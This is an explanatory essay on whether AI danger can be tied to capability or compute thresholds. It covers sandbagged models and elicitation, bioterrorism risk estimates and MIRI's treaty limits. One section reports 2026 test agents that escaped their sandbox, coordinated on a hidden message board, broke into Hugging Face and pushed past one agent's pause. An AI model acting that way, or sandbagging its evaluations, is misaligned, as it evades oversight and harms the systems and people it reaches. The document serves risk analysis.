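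The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model as examples, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its full ability, however many examples it saw. They think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with a model that surpassed every human expert, since nobody could write examples good enough to bring out its full ability.

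A tester who can recognise good answers but cannot supply them can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden ability at writing code and explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer after the model has produced one, and the locked model rarely did.

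Locks added by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock that is meant to be harder to break, because it changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Its evaluators don't have the password, but they can recover part of the suppressed ability simply by writing the beginning of the model's answer.

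*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies fine-tuned locks, which Hofstätter and colleagues had also studied in 2025. Its method changes a model's internal activity while the model runs and needs no retraining. The method matched fine-tuning at drawing out hidden abilities across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On a set of locked models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. A tester without a password to check against might have taken the 44% recovery for a success, unaware that more than half of the hidden performance was missing.

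These experiments suggest that if a model still cannot do a task after testers fine-tune it on plenty of good examples, it is probably not hiding the ability behind a simple trigger such as a password. Abilities that a model picked up in passing may be harder to draw out, because the researchers had specially trained most of their models in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for reasons more complicated than a missing password.

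When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method does not settle which happened. Good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never otherwise have produced, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. An ability that appears after one training example was almost certainly there already, while one that takes a hundred thousand may be new. The distinction hardly matters for models with open weights, since anyone can repeat the training. It matters much more if the developer keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune.

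### Could an existing model already be catastrophic?

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that leading models have large abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. When GPT-3 appeared, people knew little of what it could do. Companies now work on the next model before they understand the last one. By the time a test shows that a model has reached a red line, its real abilities may be well past that line. The strongest version of this claim is that a clever enough prompt or scaffold could make a model already in circulation catastrophic. One commenter gives the deliberately extreme example of an odd prompt that gets GPT-3 to explain how to make a new bioweapon.

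But for several years people have prompted, fine-tuned and built scaffolds around models that anyone can download, such as GPT-J and Llama 2, without turning them into anything like today's best. One critic of the post asked whether the leading models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with the best possible elicitation. Another asked for something useful that current models could do but that nobody was getting out of them. The answer listed techniques, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, but no such task. The post's defenders replied that this proves little, because in three years people will know tricks that nobody can name now.

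Elicitation with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 would make GPT-3 equivalent to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take a gain of more than 300 across a broad range of tasks, and nothing in the 2023 survey came close to that. The survey did include larger gains on single tasks, such as one of over 2,000 on two mathematics tests from combining cleaner data with a vote among many answers. The published evidence therefore puts a much tighter bound on gains in general ability than on gains in any one skill, and one skill might be enough for some kinds of misuse.

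A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* accepts most of this, and thinks reinforcement learning since GPT-4 has probably drawn out much of the ability that was easy to reach. The commenter also thinks a model's performance on its training tasks gives a rough limit on what better elicitation could achieve in messier work, and that spending vast amounts on run-time compute might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months. But the commenter makes an exception for bioweapons, finding it plausible that a decent amount of effort could get much more help with them out of existing models, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem.

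Reasoning models are the best evidence that large gains can go unnoticed. Another commenter, who doubts that better scaffolds would add much, took the arrival of reasoning models as a sign that earlier post-training had left a good deal of ability unused. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that training models to reason often adds more ability per unit of compute than other post-training. The 2023 survey did not include this kind of training. Developers achieved the gain through further training, which required access to the weights and a good deal of compute, rather than through clever prompting. A well-funded group with an open-weight model might be able to do the same, but a lone chatbot user could not.

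Years of public use are also weaker evidence about harm than about usefulness. Most people who experiment with models want working software or entertainment, and anyone who found a dangerous technique would have reason to keep quiet. According to the post, researchers also put far more work into improving the newest models than old ones such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. Still, given the years of public use, widely known techniques are very unlikely to make a model of GPT-3's generation capable of catastrophic harm. There is much less evidence about an open-weight model released last month, because few people have had time to explore it.

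A better test would be to take a model from 18 months ago, apply today's best techniques and measure how much ability the original evaluation missed. Repeating this with each generation would show whether that amount is growing or shrinking. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* points out the difficulty that techniques for getting more out of an old model would probably also work on new ones.

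## Can danger be tied to one level of capability?

Even if testers could measure exactly what a model can do with the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning, they would still have to decide at what level of ability it becomes dangerous. There are several reasons to doubt that such a level exists.

### Why there may be no such level

Models have uneven abilities, so any ranking of them by danger depends on how much weight someone gives each ability. If one model is better at finding software flaws and another is better at guiding laboratory work, neither is more dangerous in every respect. A single dangerous level would require every model above it to be more dangerous than every model below it. Therefore, neither a level of general ability nor an amount of compute can mark the point where danger begins. This does not rule out a separate threshold for each route to harm.

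To cause harm, a system also needs the opportunity. It must have access to a target and permission to act, somebody must direct it towards harm or it must tend that way itself, and the defences must fail. All of these can change while the model stays the same, so the same ability can carry very different levels of risk. A regulator can still use an ability as a trigger by considering the worst plausible circumstances, even though the ability is not dangerous in itself. The objection to judging danger by ability alone is weaker for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one decides what it can access and whether to remove its safety training.

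Models can also be more dangerous together than alone. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and one model can do the first six while another can do the last six. Both fail a test of the whole attack, but someone who uses both can complete it. A model below the threshold may therefore supply what another model lacks, so failing a test on its own does not show that it is safe. It is also not obvious which of the two models the rule should have covered. Developers can test a model together with the tools and models that exist at the time, but not with those that appear a year later.

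A capability threshold can still be useful if risk rises smoothly with ability. A model just below the line would be nearly as dangerous as one just above it, so the line's exact position is partly arbitrary. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is arbitrary in the same way, since driving at 69 is about as dangerous as driving at 71, but it still prevents deaths.

### Bottlenecks and tipping points

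The case for tying danger to one level of capability is strongest when a task has a bottleneck. Suppose most people could manage every step of a harmful project except one, which only a few specialists can do. A model that gets better at the easy steps changes little, but one that can supply the hard step makes the project possible for everyone who lacked only that step, and they may far outnumber the specialists. Reaching that level of capability therefore changes who can do harm.

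The argument holds only if a single step prevents most attempts to cause harm. For bioterrorism, many of the experts interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) doubted this. They said that no single technical step now blocks every attempt, and that removing any one step would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one slice raises the risk, and removing two can raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. With barriers like these, risk rises steeply as AI capability increases, but it does not jump at one particular level.

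Would-be attackers may also give up because a project takes too long. Righetti estimates that about half drop out each time the length of the project doubles. Of those willing to spend a month on it, about 32% would persist for three months and 8% for a year. Help that cut the work from a year to three months would therefore quadruple the number who persist to the end, even if it taught them only things they could eventually have learned themselves.

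At a true tipping point, a small change in ability would make an enormous difference to the outcome. Take a program that spreads from computer to computer, and let r be the average number of new machines that each captured machine takes over before somebody cleans it. Starting from one machine, the expected total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

When r is 0.9, the total is 10 machines, and when r is 0.99, it is 100. Once r exceeds 1, the program can keep spreading until it runs short of vulnerable machines. An AI system that improves itself might have a similar tipping point, where r is the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before. A system that could copy itself might also have one, at the point where it made copies faster than people could shut them down.

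Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* discusses a warning of this kind by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2026 he suggested that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize much of the internet in six months to a year, using a botnet (a large set of captured computers under one controller). The article contrasts such claims with the work of Manhattan Project physicists, who worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere lost it, and found that they could not.

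The comparison is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but the physicists had equations for both the gain and the loss of energy. Nobody has reliable equations for how quickly AI agents would spread or improve themselves, so ruling out a tipping point is as hard as locating one. The tipping point would also depend on defences, because faster repairs reduce r. A program that would spread uncontrollably against today's defences might die out against better ones.

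### Six factors behind a yearly risk

Righetti's report is the most explicit attempt to turn a test result into a probability of harm. He considers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are deliberately caused by an individual or a group of up to five. Because his model excludes states, larger organisations and attacks that do not spread from person to person, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

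The model multiplies six factors, using separate values for three groups of people where the groups differ. The table shows Righetti's central estimates, assuming no further help from AI.

| Factor | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with sufficient means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
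| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but his definition and ranges make it the share who succeed. His summary gives 33% instead of 26%.)

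Multiplying the first four rows for each group and adding the results gives about 0.008 attacks a year. A fifth of these would cause an epidemic, so the yearly probability of such an epidemic is about 0.16%. Righetti gets 0.15% from a simulation that draws each factor from a range of values, and 90% of his results lie between 0.02% and 1.4%. His estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of the simulated values. The average would be several times larger because a few of the values are extremely high.

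He then estimates the risk if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The first is passed if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 graduates to complete the laboratory work, and the second if a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory. The probability would then rise to about 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths would rise to 14,000.

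Only part of that increase follows directly from the trial result. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, and that graduates and others would become twice as likely to try once they had a better chance of success. Adding these changes one at a time to the central estimates gives:

| Assumption added | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
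| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success doubles, and others' rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.1% |

The measured ability therefore accounts for roughly a threefold increase, and the rest comes from assumptions about people outside the trial and about motives. The model does support the idea that a bottleneck changes who is dangerous, since biologists with PhDs contribute about three quarters of the original probability but only about a fifth of the final one.

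In the model, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability, whether it is the second point or the tenth, so there is no natural place to draw a line. A government could still draw one by deciding how much risk to accept. If it accepted 0.3% a year and nothing else changed, the line would be where 5.4% of graduates could do the laboratory work.

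But that answer depends heavily on the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts between 10% and 40% and which no test of an AI model can measure. At 10%, the same government could wait until 15% of graduates could do the work, well above today's level. At 40%, the yearly probability is already 0.32%, so the line would be below today's level.

Risk factors also reinforce one another. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the rate at which they try, to one per million. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. A threshold based on laboratory ability could therefore be far too lax if easier laboratory work also led more people to try it.

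Righetti estimates that if AI also helped people find a more dangerous pathogen, the yearly probability would rise only slightly, from about 1% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A single score for biological ability would therefore not distinguish a model that increased the number of possible attackers from one that increased the damage from each attack.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates of the probability were 0.1% a year before the two thresholds and 0.6% after. The summary page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the same two figures as Righetti's own estimates, but the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

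### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti also co-authored the largest public trial of the kind his threshold requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to internet access without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

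The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. An improvement of 10 points, as in Righetti's threshold, therefore looks unlikely for those models in that laboratory.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

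People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests some benefit, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, and those with the models succeeded about six days sooner. More people with the models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

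Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The estimated factor for completing all three core tasks was 1.3. Applying that factor to graduates in Righetti's model would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic only from 0.16% to 0.17%, or to 0.20% at the top of the factor's interval, 2.35.

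These small gains came from models that outperformed experts on written biology tests. This may be partly because novices don't notice when an answer is wrong or don't know what to ask next. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

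Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether they could carry out an attack. But better models and specialised tools have appeared since the study. Future users may also be better at getting help from models, since two in five participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

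A threshold based on written tests would have placed these models above expert level, even though they made little measurable difference to novices. Measured uplift would be closer to what matters, but the evidence arrives slowly. This trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models.

### Agents inside Hugging Face

In cybersecurity, the events of 2026 make it easier to separate ability from other factors. In July, AI agents taking OpenAI's internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

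In the test, ExploitGym, agents must find an answer by exploiting a software flaw. It has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They left messages for one another on an internal software server, reached the internet through it and looked for solutions on outside services. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to gain high-level access to several Hugging Face computing clusters. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

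Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They believed the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Without the ability to find and combine software flaws, a model would have stayed inside. Access mattered too, because the supposedly isolated agents shared a server that was connected to the internet. Propensity came partly from training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

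The software around a model can change how it tends to behave, even if its parameters stay the same. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and "can" suggests that the drop was smaller in some tests.

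Making a harmful behavior a hundred times rarer may not be enough to prevent it when a system runs often. Suppose one run in 100 attempted a break-in. Then 1,200 independent runs would produce about 12 attempts. If the rate fell to one run in 10,000, there would still be an 11% chance of at least one attempt in those 1,200 runs, and a service with a million runs a day would produce about 100 attempts daily.

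The runs in July were not independent either. OpenAI says the agents achieved far more by pooling their work and computing power than any one of them might have alone. They divided up the search for flaws and credentials and shared what they found. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A test of a single isolated agent would not have measured what the group was able or inclined to do.

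The disclosed harm was limited and fell far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. According to The Record, Hugging Face initially reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or its software supply chain. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, along with a database and some source-code repositories. It adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, which does not prove that the agents lacked the access to make one. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

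Part of the reason is what the agents were trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent or a person with the same access but a different aim might have done far more damage.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Access and configuration were therefore part of the cause in that case as well.

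Sceptics conclude that the incidents tell us more about the tests than about the models. Breakthrough Journal points out that OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards, given the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, and put them in a poorly secured sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The agents then used tactics that training had rewarded. On this view, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and deliberate misuse by people is the more obvious risk. The article's two writers say they have no special expertise in AI and draw on their experience of debates about environmental catastrophe.

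They are right that the incident does not show ChatGPT would do the same to its users' systems. But relying on configuration means relying on people to configure systems correctly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a server failure in early July did not realise how significant this was. They rebuilt the server and resumed the tests, and the agents soon re-established the board.

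Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A badly secured sandbox becomes dangerous only once the model inside can exploit its weaknesses. Each set of defences therefore begins to fail at some level of ability, but no single level applies to all of them.

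OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once such a model can be downloaded, its developer can no longer insist on a production harness, a monitored sandbox or a cautious system prompt. Whoever runs the model will choose the configuration, so defenders will have to prepare for the most dangerous one that somebody is likely to choose.

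## How low could the dangerous amount of compute be?

A treaty that limits training compute needs a specific threshold, even if no single amount of compute separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Its drafters have to ask how little training compute could produce a system that causes a catastrophe, which in most treaty proposals means human extinction. Nobody can measure that amount because no such system exists, so researchers have tried to put bounds on it, usually starting from the human brain.

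### From the brain to 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to run to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and considered values between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina or the visual cortex, which artificial systems can already imitate to some extent.

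Another method uses the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, which suggests a limit on how much it computes. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required.

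The central figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, is almost exactly the rated speed of one H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain working at that rate performs about 10^24 operations by age 30. Carlsmith's plausible range of rates gives 10^22 to 10^26 operations, and a rate of 10^21 FLOP/s gives 10^30.

If these estimates are right, a physical system can learn to match human ability using roughly 10^24 operations. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes "the right software", which may be very hard to create. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and none of them could do everything a 30-year-old can. Current methods also need far more data than a person does. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about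 330 million words in 30 years, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The comparison also makes the brain seem more efficient at learning than it is, because a baby does not start from arbitrary parameter values. Evolution has already shaped the brain's structure and instincts, and the figure of 10^24 leaves out that contribution, whatever its size.

10^24 isn't a minimum either. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. For example, a program can multiply two large numbers with a tiny fraction of the computation a person's brain performs to do the same. A system might also be dangerous without matching people at everything.

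### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model that, if many copies of it ran, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared several ways of counting the computation that produced human intelligence. The table uses the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

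| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
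| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these estimates are too low. The lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher than the simple calculation from Carlsmith's central figure. Cotra adjusted it upwards partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used enough compute to be transformative.

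For the neural network anchors, Cotra started from a model that performs about as many operations as a brain for each second of experience, and used scaling laws to estimate how much experience it would need. If it takes a year of experience to find out whether a change improved the model, the total experience needed becomes enormous. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

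In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report as a way of setting bounds. He explained that its calculations assume developers would train a single model by brute-force trial and error on the hardest tasks, which he thought they almost certainly wouldn't do. A breakthrough in algorithms could make most of that computation unnecessary, while a shortage of suitable training data could hold developers back even if they had plenty of compute. The anchors therefore give reason to expect that some very large amount of compute would be enough, but they are a poor guide to the smallest amount that would be.

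Events since 2020 show how quickly such a bound can go out of date. Every figure in the table assumes the methods of 2020, and Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She based this mainly on one study of image recognition and said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Scott Alexander's blog post Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual improvement at about threefold a year. Between 2020 and 2026, Cotra's rate would lower the lifetime anchor from 10^28 to between 1 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A threefold fall each year would lower it to about 10^25, the level of the European threshold. (Cotra also capped the total gain from better algorithms, which this calculation ignores.)

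Nobody has since produced a much better estimate of the requirement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about several inputs to Cotra's model, including chip prices and spending, but not about how much compute transformative AI would need. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found that the model's results are very sensitive to this requirement. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070 when it used the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' own median probability of transformative AI by then was 3.75%. They defined it by economic growth, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Still, the gap suggests that they either did not accept her estimate of the compute needed or doubted that compute would be enough.

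### MIRI's four limits

MIRI's Technical Governance Team chose its treaty limits in November 2025 on the explicit assumption that the dangerous amount of compute is unknown. It did not derive them from estimates of the brain's compute.

| Activity | Limit | MIRI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training without approval or monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | Hobbyists will not exceed it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed innocuous |
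| Post-training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can prevent large modifications |
| Any new training run | 10^24 FLOP | MIRI expects models below this level to be safe with 2025 methods, with some room for better ones |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | 16 H100-equivalents | Few individuals own so many, and smaller clusters are harder to find |

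The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that "nobody knows" how many operations it takes to train such a system, or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws cannot answer the question because they assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

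MIRI therefore describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. The lower limit involves a further gamble that illicit research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

The MIRI team thought that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it still set the cap far below them. It compared the situation to driving in fog when you know there is a cliff ahead but have almost no idea how far away it is, so the right response is to brake hard. The team also thought it plausible that AI systems would be able to do leading AI research by themselves within a couple of years. If such systems became widely available, governments would find it much harder to stop people from developing better algorithms.

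The analogy is imperfect, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP would back the car up as well as stop it. New models would have to use less compute than some existing ones. That is reasonable if the cliff is moving closer, as it does when better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and MIRI considered none of them dangerous in its sense. The cap therefore began with at least a tenfold margin. Better methods would use up a tenfold margin in 2.1 years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and in 1.3 years if it falls 6-fold. MIRI expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after it wrote, so most of the margin might be gone by then.

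A single discovery could also eliminate the cap's safety margin. The treaty's commentary cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. MIRI therefore combines the cap with a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. MIRI's May 2026 summary kept all four limits unchanged.

The post-training limit is less restrictive than the others. It would allow ten thousand times the compute used to fine-tune Toolformer, which was about 10^19 FLOP. It would prevent the largest reinforcement-learning runs on existing models but very little of the elicitation that makes a model better at one task. The treaty also allows people to keep running existing models. MIRI accepts that if one of them could already cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well.

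### What 730 days assumes

The chip limit is meant to make secret training impractically slow. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Two years is 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, so each chip would have to perform:

10^24 / (16 × 6.3 × 10^7) ≈ 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This estimate, like MIRI's one-week estimate for 10^22 FLOP, requires an H100 to run at its full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic or half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The treaty's commentary assumes half speed in 8-bit arithmetic and calls this realistic but optimistic. The treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so using them does not help a developer stay under the cap.

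At 40% utilisation, the run would take two and a half years in 8-bit arithmetic and five years in 16-bit. MIRI's assumption of a faster run is therefore cautious, since a slower one would give inspectors more time to find it. The number of chips is the greater weakness, because someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could finish in 73 days at MIRI's assumed speed. The treaty prohibits this and restricts research on training across scattered computers, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. MIRI accepts that people could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP with undeclared hardware.

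### Why eight chips?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, suggested a stricter limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, proposes banning individuals from owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. They favor a low limit because they think everyone will die if it is set too high, whereas setting it too low would stop some people from pursuing interesting projects.

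*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, sets the limit at 16 chips. A note in the draft describes this as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" and probably still safe for some time, and the draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and eight would take four, but nobody has evidence that only the slower pace is safe.

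The argument for the lower number depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose the stricter limit costs B, a catastrophe costs L, and the looser limit raises the probability of catastrophe by p. The stricter limit is better when:

p × L > B

If L is the death of eight billion people and the stricter limit does as much harm as 8,000 deaths, the limit is worthwhile even when p is one in a million.

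That makes the argument powerful, but it also makes it hard to know where to stop. The same reasoning favours four chips over eight, and one over four, as long as each step removes a little more risk. A commenter on MIRI's post thought a superintelligence could be built with 10^20 FLOP, which takes one H100 a little over a day, but added that no government could enforce such a limit, so a sensible plan should not depend on it. MIRI likewise chose its numbers partly by judging what could be enforced and how much interference hobbyists and universities would tolerate. Sixteen H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

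### Putting a probability on the cliff

To see what the precautionary argument requires, suppose the dangerous amount of compute is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 would allow the first two of those six orders of magnitude, so the probability that the cap is above the dangerous amount is 1/3.

If the range runs from 10^a to 10^b, the cap is 10^c, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the probability is:

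P = (c − a + t × log₁₀ g) / (b − a)

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. With g = 6, log₁₀ g is 0.78, so the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.46 after one year and to 0.59 after two. It reaches 1 after a little over five years, when the cap would certainly be too high. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year instead, the probability after one year would be 0.41.

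The result depends heavily on the range, as the table shows for a sixfold yearly fall.

| Assumed range, FLOP | Cap of 10^26, at start | Cap of 10^26, after a year | Cap of 10^24, at start | Cap of 10^24, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^30 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10^25 to 10^30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^22 to 10^30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10^24 to 10^28 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 |
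| 10^24 to 10^41 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10^28 to 10^41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who takes Cotra's lifetime anchor as the minimum and her evolution anchor as the maximum would consider both caps safe for at least a year. But someone who thinks the minimum could be 10^22, the low end calculated from Carlsmith's range, would reject both.

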